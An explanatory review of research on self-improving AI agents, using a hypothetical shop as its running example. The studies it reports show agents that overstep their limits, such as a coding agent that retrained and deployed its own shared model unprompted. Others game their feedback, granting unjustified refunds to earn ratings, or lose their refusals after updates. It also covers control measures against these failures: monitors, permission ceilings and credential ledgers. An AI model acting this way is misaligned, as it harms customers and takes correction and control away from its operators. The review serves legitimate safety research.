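In *Predict Before You Modify*, Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026) use a forecast to improve a change before testing it. They start from Hyperagents, a program by Zhang and colleagues that can edit every part of itself, and add an Improvement Dynamics Model (IDM). The IDM is an editable program that prompts a language model with fixed weights to forecast the result of each task. For coding tasks, it gives probabilities for four outcomes: a working solution, a solution that fails its tests, a run that doesn't finish, and a finished run with no solution. The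 last three score zero but need different repairs.

The meta-agent gets one chance to revise its draft if

*ŷ* − *b* < *y*,

where *ŷ* is the predicted score, *b* the average amount by which recent forecasts were too high, and *y* the parent's score. Suppose the forecast is 45%, past forecasts were 10 points too high and the parent scored 40%. The corrected forecast is 35%, so the meta-agent sees the predictions and revises its draft. The system tests the final version whatever the forecast, so a poor forecast cannot by itself block a good change.

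The forecaster has an acceptance rule of its own. Every five rounds, the meta-agent writes a new version, which must forecast the next five changes better than the current one. Those results do not exist when the meta-agent writes the new version, so it cannot fit them in advance. The main measure is the Brier loss,

Σ (forecast probability − actual result)²,

summed over the possible outcomes, where the actual result is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. In one case, a change failed its tests. An early forecaster had put the chance of success at 57% and of test failure at 34%, while an updated one gave 32% and 58%. The loss fell from roughly 0.8 to 0.3.

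On a set of coding tasks, Xie and colleagues compared several versions over 40 rounds, with five runs of each. The table reports medians across runs, except that the amount of text is a mean:

| Version | Best score so far, averaged over rounds | Average success of new agents on ten screening tasks | Text processed (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents | 21.0 | 17.0% | 49 |
| Revise every draft, no forecast | 26.2 | 29.3% | 139 |
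| Revise every draft with a forecast | 28.9 | 36.5% | 208 |
| Revise when the forecast is poor | 30.6 | 29.5% | 170 |

The selective version's 30.6 is 46% higher than Hyperagents' result, but the selective version processed more than three times as much text. When both processed the same amount, its lead was 10.9%. On 166 tasks not used in the search, the selective version's agents solved 22 more than the initial agent, while Hyperagents' solved 9 more. This is good evidence that the whole procedure improves agents, although the extra text processed may explain part of the difference.

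It is less clear that the forecasts caused the improvement. Revising every draft without a forecast produced about half of the gain in the table's first column of scores. Over five runs, the selective version scored 4.4 points higher than that simpler method, but the 95% interval ran from −6.5 to 9.3, so the forecasts may have added nothing. In one example, an edit had left instructions outside a text string and broken the program, and the forecaster gave an 88% chance that every run would fail to finish. The meta-agent repaired the fault, but an ordinary syntax check would also have found it.

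### Improvement without task scores

In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (November 2026) propose relying on such checks instead of task scores. They argue that repeated testing is expensive and fits the agent to its benchmark. They also argue that a model can read the code and judge which parts of two good candidates would work well together, which a score does not show.

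The ELITE system keeps the model fixed and proposes seven improvements in each round. It applies each one separately to the same parent agent and discards versions that fail automatic checks, for example by not running or by editing forbidden files. A model then reads the remaining versions and writes one new agent that combines their compatible features. This agent replaces the parent if it passes stricter checks of the same kind, including short trials of its tools and main program.

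Ren and colleagues used 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a software repair benchmark, as the target. They compared ELITE with DGM and the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which favours agents whose descendants do well. Both used results on the 60 tasks to guide their search. Two other benchmarks, with 50 tasks each, tested whether the gains carried over. The scores are success rates with DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

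| Version | SWE-bench Pro (target) | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| DGM | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| HGM | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |
| ELITE, keeping the best-scoring candidate instead of combining | 91.7 | 70.0 | 62.0 |
| ELITE without automatic checks | 59.4 | 51.3 | 45.3 |

ELITE took 4.9 hours and cost about $8, while DGM took 43 hours and cost $45. The table also supports the worry about overfitting to a benchmark, since DGM gained almost 27 points on its target benchmark and nothing on the others. Choosing candidates by score raised ELITE's result on the target and lowered it on the other two benchmarks. However, that variant ran only once, and its deficit on SWE-bench Verified is less than two tasks.

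These results are evidence against repeatedly selecting on a small set of tasks. They don't show that testing on fresh tasks would do harm, because none of the versions did that. ELITE also has an acceptance rule, which requires the new agent to work but not to be better, and the gains disappeared without it.

The rule cannot detect an agent that still works but has become worse. In the run that Ren and colleagues examined most closely, two of the five accepted updates lowered the score, and the researchers found this only in later tests. Scoring those five versions on the 60 tasks would have taken 300 task runs, compared with about 800 for DGM or HGM. An operator could run that many, and would need a similar test anyway to know whether the final agent was worth installing.

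Most of the gain in that run came from the first accepted update, which raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%. Six of the seven separate candidates in that round scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, so almost any would have been a good choice. The starting agent was very basic and could edit an existing file only by replacing its whole contents. Testing matters more once the obvious improvements have been made and fewer proposals help. ELITE also improved an established agent running on Claude Opus 5.5, from 71.7% to 83.3% on the target benchmark and by 6 to 8 points on the others, so its success does not depend entirely on a weak starting agent.

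The approach applies only to changes whose value a model can judge by reading them, so it can't be used for new weights. It would also miss the shop's outdated refund record, because an agent runs as well with the old return period as with the new one.

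## Harm caused by updates

An update can raise an agent's task score and still make the agent less safe. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use "misevolution" for cases where an agent's own updates lead to unintended, harmful behaviour, which can happen without an attacker.

In one experiment, a simulated customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of requests and stored its actions and the feedback in memory. Every 10 rounds, the researchers gave it 10 test requests. The share of unsafe responses was stable until round 60, when it jumped. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began to use refunds to earn ratings. An operator who watched only the ratings might have mistaken this for an improvement.

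### Four parts of an agent, before and after updates

Shao and colleagues tested updates to weights, memory, tools and workflow, which is the arrangement of model calls in the control code:

- *Weights.* In Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding tasks, solves them and trains on the results.
- *Memory of strategies.* SE-Agent, a coding agent, summarised what had worked in three rounds of software repairs and had the summaries in its input afterwards.
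- *Memory of feedback.* Seven models received hand-written records of past actions and ratings, followed by a new request.
- *Tools the agent writes.* Agents wrote a tool for one harmless task, then received a similar task with a hidden hazard, such as an archive file built to overwrite system files.
- *Tools from the internet.* Agents decided whether to adopt popular software projects in which the researchers had hidden malicious code.
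- *Workflow.* AFlow, a program that searches for better workflows, spent 20 rounds rearranging a coding agent's model calls to raise its score on programming tasks.

| Part | Measure | Before | After | With a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (7-billion-parameter base model) | Safe responses to harmful requests | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory of strategies | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
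| Memory of feedback (average) | Unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Tools the agent writes (average of eight models) | Unsafe handling of the second task | No comparison | 65.5% | Not tested |
| Tools from the internet (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | Refusals of malicious projects | No comparison | 2.7% | 68.5% |
| Workflow | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Every model that trained on its own data became less safe, even when the data contained nothing openly harmful. A filter for harmful examples would therefore not have prevented the decline. In a 200-step run, safety fell gradually. A short round of safety training afterwards did not restore the original level. Before training, SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising on its own failures, refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites. Afterwards, it carried out the instructions and clicked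 on the sites.

SE-Agent's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 45 percentage points, even though its weights never changed. The share of these requests it completed rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, and in another quarter of cases it neither refused nor succeeded. Instructing the agent to treat memories as references and decide independently restored 12.5 of the 45 points.

The memories of feedback led to some alarming answers. A medical agent told a user who had been shot to stay calm and breathe deeply, because reassurance had earned good feedback before. The researchers wrote those memories themselves, so the 71.8% figure shows that such records can mislead strong models but doesn't measure how often a working agent would collect them.

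The results for tools are harder to interpret as harm from updates, because nobody tested whether an agent that wrote fresh code for the second task would have been more careful. The 65.5% also combines two faults. In 34.5% of cases the stored tool was itself insecure, and in 31.0% the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely. In one example, an agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. Shao and colleagues propose scanning each new tool, which on its own could address only the first fault, and having a model check the tool again on reuse.

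Explicitly instructing agents to assess the safety of tools from the internet helped a great deal, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still accepted almost a third of the malicious projects. An operator would also need to know how many harmless projects the instruction makes an agent refuse.

The workflow result has a simple possible explanation. AFlow settled on a workflow that generates three answers and chooses among them, and the choosing step tended to prefer detailed answers. If each answer were a refusal 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, and the choosing step passed over refusals whenever it could, the whole agent would refuse

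0.363³ ≈ 0.048, or 4.8% of requests.

The measured rate was 5.6%. Refusals are not really independent, since some requests are much more obviously harmful than others. Still, the calculation shows how a reasonable-looking change could remove most refusals without making the model itself any more likely to comply. An instruction to consider safety when choosing an answer recovered only a quarter of the loss.

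### Ordinary memories and saved skills

Later work supports the finding on memory. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents collect memories only from harmless web and household tasks, then gave them harmful ones. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks that four of the seven models completed, before and after:

| Model | BrowserART (web) | Agent-SafetyBench (web) | SafeAgentBench (household) |
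|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

Some of these differences are weak evidence on their own. The BrowserART percentages are consistent with a test of 100 tasks, in which case Claude's six-point rise would have a standard error of about 5.6 points. But the rate rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks, and chance is unlikely to explain all 21 rises, even though the results aren't independent because the models faced the same tasks.

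A control experiment ruled out input length as the main cause. GPT-4o completed 51% of the BrowserART tasks with memories the agent collected as it worked. It completed 38% when the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, close to the original 37%. Retrieving more memories at once made GPT-4o less safe.

Zhao and colleagues also examined cases where memories turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the memories described how to carry out an action, which seems to have made the agents more inclined to act. On the household tasks, however, 18% to 39% of the changes happened because memories helped the agent format its output correctly. In those cases, the agent may have become able to finish a harmful task that it had previously failed by accident. An operator who counts only completed harmful tasks cannot tell whether the agent has become more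 able or more willing to do them, so it helps to count refusals too.

Storing refusals in memory limited the harm, but the agent then completed fewer ordinary tasks. If the shop's agent stored many refused refund claims, it might start to refuse valid ones.

Memories can also carry specific harmful steps. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested saved skills in 21 combinations of four agents and six skill-updating methods. Each agent worked through 18 learning tasks, half of them malicious, and updated its skills after every three. The researchers then cleared everything except the skills and gave the agent three harmless tasks.

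In one case, a user asks a coding agent to write a script that sends private settings files to a team address, and to save it as the standard set-up skill. In a later session, someone asks only for the standard set-up. The agent follows the saved skill and sends that person's private settings to an outside address, although it handles the same request safely without the skill.

All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into the new session. Updating improved performance on harmless tasks in 15 combinations and increased harm on malicious tasks in 17, so anyone choosing a method by usefulness alone would have missed the increase in harm. Mao and colleagues' conclusion that the risk comes from updating skills itself is too broad, because half of the learning tasks were malicious and all four agents ran on the same model. The experiment shows how harm can persist, but it doesn't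 measure how often harm would arise from the shop's usual requests.

Their remedy, SafeEvolve, checks each skill twice. When an agent writes a skill, a critic marks the unsafe passages, and another step may delete or narrow them but not add text. When the agent later looks for a skill, the system ranks the candidates by usefulness minus risk, and it retires skills that repeatedly cause harm. In tests on OpenClaw, harm in the new session fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the agent also did less useful work there. A variant that first tries repaired skills on harmless tasks kept usefulness within 1.3 points of the unprotected agent's, with harm at 5.3%. Telling an agent to treat its memories with caution reduced harm by a much smaller proportion, although the two remedies were tested differently.

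### Whether the parts can be ranked by risk

A selector that weighed safety would need to know which parts are most dangerous to update. The closest comparison in Shao and colleagues' results is between memory and workflow, because both experiments used the same benchmark of harmful coding requests. But the ranking depends on the measure:

| Measure | Memory | Workflow | Larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
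| Fall in refusals, in points | 45.0 | 30.7 | Memory |
| Share of original refusals lost | 45% | 85% | Workflow |
| Rise in completed harmful requests, in points | 20.0 | 28.7 | Workflow |
| Completed harmful requests, after ÷ before | 34 | 1.5 | Memory |

The two agents also ran on different models, and the one with the new workflow refused few harmful requests even before the update. Results for a single part also vary widely. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, memory raised the completion of harmful tasks by 1.8 to 16 points, depending on the model, the benchmark and how the agent gathered its memories.

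*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, a survey from June 2026, divides an agent into five modules and the update process into five stages, then rates each of the 25 combinations. It rates 17 as critical, with no effective defence, and seven as high. The module that redesigns the agent itself is critical at every stage because its updates can rewrite the safety checks. But the ratings mainly concern deliberate attacks and are based on the survey's analysis rather than a common measurement. They are also of little help in choosing which parts to update, since most combinations have the same rating.

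Researchers therefore cannot yet rank the parts reliably. They could start with copies of one agent and update a different part of each until all the copies had improved equally on useful tasks, then test every copy on the same harmful requests. In the shop, this would show whether a new instruction or a round of fine-tuning is the safer way to stop the agent from misreading exchange requests.

### A coding agent that retrained its own model

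In the experiments so far, the researchers decided which part would change. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes a coding agent that chose to change the weights without being told to.

The security company Irregular built a system in which one open-weights model, whose weights anyone can download, powered both an application that translated plain requests into queries and the coding agent that maintained the application. The queries were in kelp, a language Irregular had invented, and the application initially got none of the test queries right. The researchers told the coding agent that users were getting wrong outputs and asked it to make the system handle those queries correctly. They did not mention training, weights or deployment.

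The coding agent traced the errors to the shared model, fine-tuned it and deployed the new version. This replaced the model behind the application and, as a side effect, the model behind all future copies of the coding agent itself.

The researchers constructed this setting, using an invented language that the model could not have learned before the test and giving the agent the weights, training tools and a way to deploy the result. The experiment shows that a routine repair can lead to retraining when an agent has all three, but it does not show how often this happens in companies.

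Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when the application offered an obvious fix. Capable models proposed it even when neither the task nor the code suggested training, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), where models edited their weights directly, an open model with 27 billion parameters improved itself, while smaller ones made no edit or broke themselves. If this pattern holds, stronger models will finish more of the updates they propose.

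Irregular also demonstrated two kinds of lasting damage from retraining. In one case, the model memorized sensitive information and could later reproduce it without access to the source. In the other, it lost a refusal it had previously learned. Both changes reached every service and coding agent that used the shared model. Deleting the original file would not remove the information from the weights, and testing the model on kelp queries would not reveal the lost refusal.

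If the shop used the same model for its customer service agent and for the meta-agent that maintains that agent, fine-tuning the model to fix the 10 misread requests would also change the meta-agent. The operator could run the two agents on separate copies of the model, or leave the weights out of the mutable scope. The operator could also detect an unexpected replacement by comparing the deployed model's digital fingerprint with the approved version's, but this would not show what the new model had learned.

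### Six warning signs

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, describe six ways in which harm can persist or grow as a system updates itself. One update can produce several of them, and they need not occur in any order. The examples below apply them to the shop:

| Form of harm | Possible sign in the shop | What experiments have shown | What remains an argument |
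|---|---|---|---|
| Intent drift: priorities move away from the intended goal | Ratings and refunds rise while fewer refunds follow the policy | One rewarded refund changed a simulated agent's later behaviour | Priorities keep shifting over many updates |
| Error accumulation: later updates build on earlier mistakes | New skills rely on old notes that nobody has checked | Safety fell gradually over 200 steps of self-training | One early mistake causes a chain of later ones |
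| Experience contamination: false or unsafe material enters memory | A one-time exception becomes a general rule | Agents saved unsafe steps from malicious tasks and reused them | Ordinary work often produces equally harmful records |
| Safety-property erosion: a reliable limit weakens | The agent answers requests it used to refuse | Refusals fell after updates to weights, memory and workflow | Protections survive, or fail, over long series of mixed updates |
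| Evaluator drift or selection distortion: the scoring changes or favours the wrong updates | Scores rise while complaints increase | Model judges favour certain positions and styles of answer | Revising a judge on answers it chose earlier deepens its blind spots |
| Inheritance and propagation: harm reaches later versions or other agents | A fault remains after someone deletes its source | Saved skills carried harm into new sessions, and one retrained model changed every service that used it | Harm continues through many generations of agents |

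The evidence is strongest for erosion of safety properties, because several research groups have found it in different parts of an agent. The evidence for intent drift is much weaker. Gong and colleagues cite experiments in which narrow training changed a model's broader behaviour, but they note that this does not establish drift across successive updates. The refund experiment comes closer to showing such drift, since the agent's behaviour changed as it gathered memories, but the experiment covered only one simulated service.

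Stored claims about permission deserve particular attention. EAL-Bench, a study that Gong and colleagues cite, links false memories of permission to unauthorised actions. If the shop agent's memory contains a note that a manager approved refunds above the usual limit, the operator can check the note against the manager's messages, since the agent's confidence in it does not show that it is true.

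When two versions of an agent share a fault, it is easy to conclude wrongly that one inherited it from the other. Both may grant bad refunds because one passed a faulty skill to the other, or because both learned from the same misleading customer ratings. Deleting the skill would solve the problem only in the first case. Gong and colleagues therefore recommend recording where each update came from and testing descendants separately. The records alone may not be enough, because in one experiment they cite, a model transmitted a trait through generated data that did not mention the trait.

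### What a safety check has to catch

Before each update takes effect, the agent could be tested on a fixed set of requests it should refuse, such as one for another customer's address, and a set it should fulfil. The second set would reveal the over-refusal that Zhao and colleagues found. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes similar tests in a wider risk assessment, comparing models' unsafe responses with and without accumulated memories. Task scores cannot replace these tests, and even a separate safety score can be wrong by chance, as with any other acceptance test.

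The number of test requests limits what a check can detect. If an agent fails a share *p* of the relevant requests, its chance of passing *n* independent tests is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An agent that fails 26% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 10 tests in a row. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about the same chance of passing 300. Ten requests were enough to reveal the sudden change in Shao and colleagues' refund experiment, but ten would often miss a small change.

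It is less certain when to check for harm, because the experiments disagree about how it develops. Safety fell gradually during Absolute-Zero's training. A comparison with only the previous version could miss such a decline, so the FDA's advice to test against the original as well applies here. With memory, the refund experiment showed no harm until one incident, whereas in Zhao and colleagues' tests the completion of harmful tasks rose early and stayed high. These results may differ because the harms were different, but they still make a few weeks without an incident poor evidence that a memory is safe.

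Mao and colleagues suggest checking separately whether the agent wrote an unsafe skill, whether it later retrieved that skill, and whether it followed it. A test that checks only the final action would miss an unsafe skill that the agent did not retrieve during the test. The same updating method failed at different steps on different agents, so an operator cannot assume that a safeguard that worked for one agent will work for another.

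The check also has to cover the route that updates take. The June 2026 survey tested Hermes, an agent that writes its own skills, with 40 planted attacks. Its security scanner blocked only one of them on the route the agent uses to update itself, so an operator could have a scanner installed and still have almost no protection against what the agent saves.

### How long the experiments ran

The shop's agent could receive hundreds of updates a year, to several parts. The experiments are mostly shorter and usually change one part at a time:

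| Experiment | Length | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| SE-Agent | Three rounds | Memory |
| SafeEvolve and the skill tests | Six updates | Skills |
| AFlow | 20 rounds | Workflow |
| Refund experiment | 100 rounds | Memory |
| Absolute-Zero safety run | 200 steps | Weights |
| Zhao and colleagues' longest runs | About 800 steps | Memory |

These lengths are not directly comparable, because a training step and a round of customer requests are different amounts of experience. In Zhao and colleagues' longest runs, safety continued to decline. No experiment in the table lets a selector switch between updating weights, memory and tools, as SIA and RSIFlow partly do, so we cannot tell from these results whether a later update to one part would repair the harm caused by updating another or make it worse.

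*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 683 papers, finds the same gap in the wider literature. Most of the work concerns what enters an agent's memory, what the agent retrieves, and how to contain harm when it appears. There is little evidence on repairing skills or weights derived from a harmful record, or on retesting an agent after it resumes learning. The June survey also calls for long-term safety monitoring.

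Chen and colleagues point out that an attack needs only one successful path, while a recovery has to cover every place where the harmful material could become active again. Blocking a bad refund stops that payment but leaves the memory that prompted it. Deleting the memory may leave a skill that the agent derived from it, and later fine-tuning may have trained the model on both. To check whether a repair lasted, the operator would have to repeat the safety tests over the weeks after the agent resumes its updates.

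## Approving and undoing changes

Suppose the shop's operator watches the support agent for a month and then lets it pay refunds of up to $100 without asking. A week later, the meta-agent gives it a new skill for handling complaints. The permission is attached to the agent's account, so the new version can also pay these refunds without asking, even though the operator has only judged the old one. The limits agreed before release specify which parts may change, but not whether the agent keeps its permissions after a change.

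### Competence and authority

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes three things an update can change. Competence is what the agent can work out or plan. Affordance is what its tools let it attempt. Authority is what the surrounding system lets it do on someone's behalf.

An agent's improvement at judging refund claims is not in itself a reason to raise its refund limit. A good record suggests that the agent will use a permission well on ordinary requests. It doesn't show that the agent would resist instructions hidden in a customer's email, or that a new tool does only what the old one did. If the record comes from the agent's own work logs, the agent also partly controls the evidence for expanding its permissions.

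The authority a task needs can change even if the agent stays the same. A coding agent may use the same model and tools to publish its code as it did to test it, but publishing affects other people.

### A ceiling that evidence cannot raise

Zhang and Zhang propose that each grant of permission fix three things at the start: a ceiling *B*, which is the set of effects the agent may ever have under that grant; a starting authority within the ceiling; and a "transition envelope", a list of the kinds of change that the grant survives. If the system later proposes a new level of authority, a monitor outside the agent applies

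*P*ₜ = *P*ₜᵖʳᵒᵖ ∩ *B*,

where *P*ₜᵖʳᵒᵖ is the proposed authority and *P*ₜ the authority that takes effect. The overlap (∩) removes anything above the ceiling. Authority can fall at any time, but it can rise only when the agent meets a condition on evidence that the grant specifies. Only a new grant from the user, or in the shop from the operator, can change *B*.

With a ceiling of $100 per refund, and an envelope that allows edits to memory and skills but not a new model, the shop's agent might go through these stages:

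| Event | Active refund limit |
|---|---|
| The operator issues the grant | $30 |
| Complaints rise, and the system lowers the limit at once | $10 |
| Staff check 200 refunds and find them sound | $100 |
| After a faultless month, the system proposes $150 | $100 |
| Someone replaces the model | None, until the operator issues a new grant |

The last row applies even if the new model requests only $5 refunds, because the operator never agreed to let that model use the permission.

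The formal result is that every protected effect stays within a ceiling that a user issued. The proof is a chain of inclusions:

Eff(*S*, *a*) ⊆ Req(*a*) ⊆ *P*ₜ ⊆ *B*.

Eff is what action *a* actually does when the agent is in state *S*, and Req is what the monitor believes the action will do. The result needs four assumptions:

- every protected action passes through the monitor;
- the monitor's account of an action covers everything the action does;
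- all authority, including any that the agent passes to helpers, lies within some user's ceiling;
- the agent cannot alter the monitor.

The proof is short because it relies heavily on its assumptions. Suppose an update makes the courier tool send customers' addresses to a marketing firm whenever it books a collection. If the monitor detects only the booking, the second assumption is false and the guarantee no longer holds. The result also doesn't cover whether an action is right. Fifty undeserved refunds of $100 would each stay within the ceiling but together cost the shop $5,000. The full model also allows a grant to have a total budget, which could limit the loss.

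If the agent can itself produce the evidence for a higher limit, *B* is still the only secure bound. An operator should therefore set the ceiling as if the agent would reach it and then behave badly. A tighter guarantee requires evidence the agent can't create, such as an independent test or a person's signature.

Zhang and Zhang list six overlapping classes of change that should prompt a fresh look at a permission. The examples here come from the shop:

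| Class | Example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | New model, instruction or skill | Re-examine the agent, and continue only if the envelope allows this kind of change |
| Capability | The courier tool gains access to the internet | Recalculate what the agent can do, then reduce its authority or request a new grant |
| Delegation | The agent creates a helper to book collections | Give the helper only what that job needs |
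| Task or phase | The agent moves from drafting refunds to paying them | Use separate permissions for each phase |
| Trust context | Text from a customer's email becomes a stored rule | Track the source, and review before high-impact actions |
| Enforcement | Someone changes the refund check or the log | Block protected actions until an outside authority approves the change |

There are no test results for any of these classes. The paper proposes an experiment that would count needless suspensions, requests for new permission and unauthorised effects after updates, but the experiment has not been run.

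### Permissions that multiply when agents do

A limit on each agent doesn't limit what several agents can do together. If an agent with a budget of $100 produces three successors that each inherit its permissions, the three can spend $300 in total, even though each passes its own check. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes other ways that individually acceptable versions can cause trouble. One copy might have permission to read private data and another to send messages outside the company, and together they could leak the data. A system that starts a new version before stopping the old one may leave both able to spend if it crashes in between.

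Their remedy is a ledger that the agents cannot edit. It gives every version, or "generation", its own identity, which records its parent and a fresh serial number along with a fingerprint of its code and settings. A successor receives part of what its parent has left, not a copy of what its parent began with. In the same transaction, the ledger activates the successors and stops the parent from acting. For each original grant, it enforces

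(everything spent so far) + (everything live versions can still spend) ≤ (the original budget).

The shop's agent could go through this sequence:

| Step | Spent so far | Still available |
|---|---|---|
| The agent receives its budget | $0 | $100 |
| It pays $40 in refunds | $40 | $60 |
| Successors A, B and C replace it | $40 | $30 + $20 + $10 |
| A pays $15 | $55 | $15 + $20 + $10 |
| The operator replaces A with the original agent's code | $55 | $15 + $20 + $10 |

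The two amounts always add up to $100. After the rollback, the restored code has $15 to spend, because the ledger treats it as a new generation descended from A. It cannot reuse the permission that the same code once held, so it needs new approval. The operator can also revoke an ancestor. The ledger then rejects the next request from every descendant, even a copy that was offline at the time. Such an agent can regain authority only if someone independent issues a new grant.

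Zhu and Wang built a prototype and wrote 32 test cases, 14 that it should allow and 18 that it should refuse. It decided all 32 as intended. They also classified the cases under simplified versions of other rules:

| Rule | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Permission lasts as long as the session | 14 of 32 |
| Any change to the agent cancels permission | 18 of 32 |
| Permission passes down a chain that someone can revoke | 23 of 32 |
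| Each new version must stay under a fixed ceiling | 29 of 32 |
| Full succession procedure | 32 of 32 |

The session rule allowed everything and the exact-match rule refused everything, so their scores depend only on the mix of cases. The fixed ceiling missed three cases, including the one with copied budgets. Because the researchers chose both the cases and the right answers, the scores show that the prototype follows its design, but they don't measure how often such failures occur in practice.

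Other tests checked the accounting and recovery. After one version had used 90 units of a 100-unit budget, its successor could use only 10. When the researchers stopped the program at 16 points during a handover, it always recovered with exactly one version active. They also placed the ledger around two public systems, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, they specified a single code edit instead of running the system's self-improvement loop.

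Unlike the refund example, the prototype lets only one live agent hold a given permission, so A, B and C could not all pay refunds unless the operator defined separate permissions, such as one for each country. The prototype also doesn't verify who sends a request, which a working system would have to do.

### Credentials tied to a configuration

A ledger can act on an update only if the update is detected. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) suggests tying an agent's credentials, the digital keys it uses to reach other systems, to a fingerprint of its current instructions, model, tools and memory. The fingerprint would be a hash, a short code calculated from these contents, so even a one-letter edit would almost certainly change it. Any change to the hash would cancel the credentials until someone authorised the agent again.

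For an agent that rewrites its memory every hour, this means 24 new authorisations a day. If a person needed five minutes to review each one, the reviews would take two hours a day. If the agent also had to wait 15 minutes for each approval, it would be without credentials a quarter of the time. The system could issue new credentials automatically, but a hash shows only that something changed. Correcting a spelling mistake and adding a rule to approve every refund would both change the hash, and automatic renewal would let both through.

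The computation itself takes very little time. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, built certificates that name an agent's model and contain a hash of its tools and their permissions. A check takes 97 microseconds, and in tests with 5 to 20 agents the whole system added less than 0.02% to the running time. It detected all seven attacks in those tests, with no false alarms. But Zhou leaves memory out of the hash because memory changes with each interaction, while tools change rarely. The certificate would therefore have remained valid throughout the simulated experiment in which memories led an agent to buy good ratings with refunds.

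The check has other gaps. When a tool's code is private, the hash covers only the published description, so a courier company could change how its service works without affecting the certificate. Detecting a swapped model requires either special hardware or rerunning recorded requests and comparing the answers.

Other proposals also avoid renewing credentials at every change. *Agentic JWT Protocol* (2026), a draft internet specification, defines an agent's fingerprint by its instructions, tools and model settings. *Episodic-to-Semantic Consolidation Without Identity Drift* (2026) keeps memory outside the certified identity, so an agent can condense its experiences without a new certificate. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026) goes further for robots. Installing a new version of a robot's grasping software doesn't change the robot's identity, but adding or removing an ability does, as do a few other explicit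 operations. The operator's certificate therefore stays valid through routine upgrades, and safety depends on the staged tests that each upgrade must pass.

As a compromise, the shop could put the refund rules in the fingerprint and leave out notes on individual customers. The agent could write proposed changes to the rules in a separate file and keep using the approved version until a daily review, which would reduce 24 approvals to one. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes a similar delay for skills. Under that proposal, the agent cannot change a skill during a session without a person's approval, and the new version needs verification before the next session. However, an urgent correction, such as the 14-day return period, would also wait unless staff could approve it early.

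### Separating the proposer from the approver

A review offers little protection if the meta-agent can approve its own work. Gong and colleagues recommend separating the power to propose a lasting update from the power to approve it. A separate reviewing program is not enough if it misses the same errors as the meta-agent, as another copy of the same model probably would. If an update changes the evaluator or the update procedure, approval should come from an authority that the update cannot modify or replace.

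Zhu and Wang build part of this rule into their ledger, which rejects a new version if the same party controls both the proposer and the certifier. The prototype relies on a fixed list of who controls what, so it would miss two accounts that look independent but secretly work together.

Gong and colleagues also want more review for changes that can spread further or last longer. In the shop, an automatic test might be enough for a note about one customer. An engineer should approve a change to the courier tool after testing the other programs that call it. Retraining a shared model needs even more review because it can also change the meta-agent, as it did in Irregular's experiment.

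The paper argues that the record of each accepted update's origin should also cover the evidence for the update, who verified it, any permissions it changed and what depends on it. The paper draws these principles from a survey of the field and doesn't test them in a system.

### What a rollback leaves behind

Those records matter most when an approved update turns out to be bad. Deleting a bad skill or memory does not remove any later skill or successor model derived from it.

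*When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in an agent that wrote skills while working through 50 command-line tasks. One version kept every new skill, while another first tested each skill alone and then in combination with others.

| Round | Skills, keeping all | Success | Skills, with tests | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 48% | 5 | 52% |
| 2 | 68 | 60% | 15 | 58% |
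| 3 | 105 | 62% | 25 | 62% |
| 4 | 141 | 52% | 30 | 68% |
| 5 | 179 | 50% | 37 | 72% |

Without the tests, success fell by 12.3 points between rounds 3 and 5. Removing the eight skills that caused the harm recovered 1.7 points, and removing the skills derived from them recovered another 5.0. Neither step recovered the remaining 5.6 points. In one case, a faulty skill for resolving conflicts between versions of code had led to two more skills, which kept causing failures after the researchers deleted the original. The shares are rough because the 95% intervals are about 30 points wide.

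Shang and colleagues conclude that no later repair could restore the agent, but their conclusion covers only repairs that delete skills from the final collection. An operator who had saved all 105 skills from round 3 could have reloaded them, because the model had not changed. The operator would have lost the 74 skills added since, including any good ones. If the weights or memory had also changed, the operator would have needed saved copies of those too.

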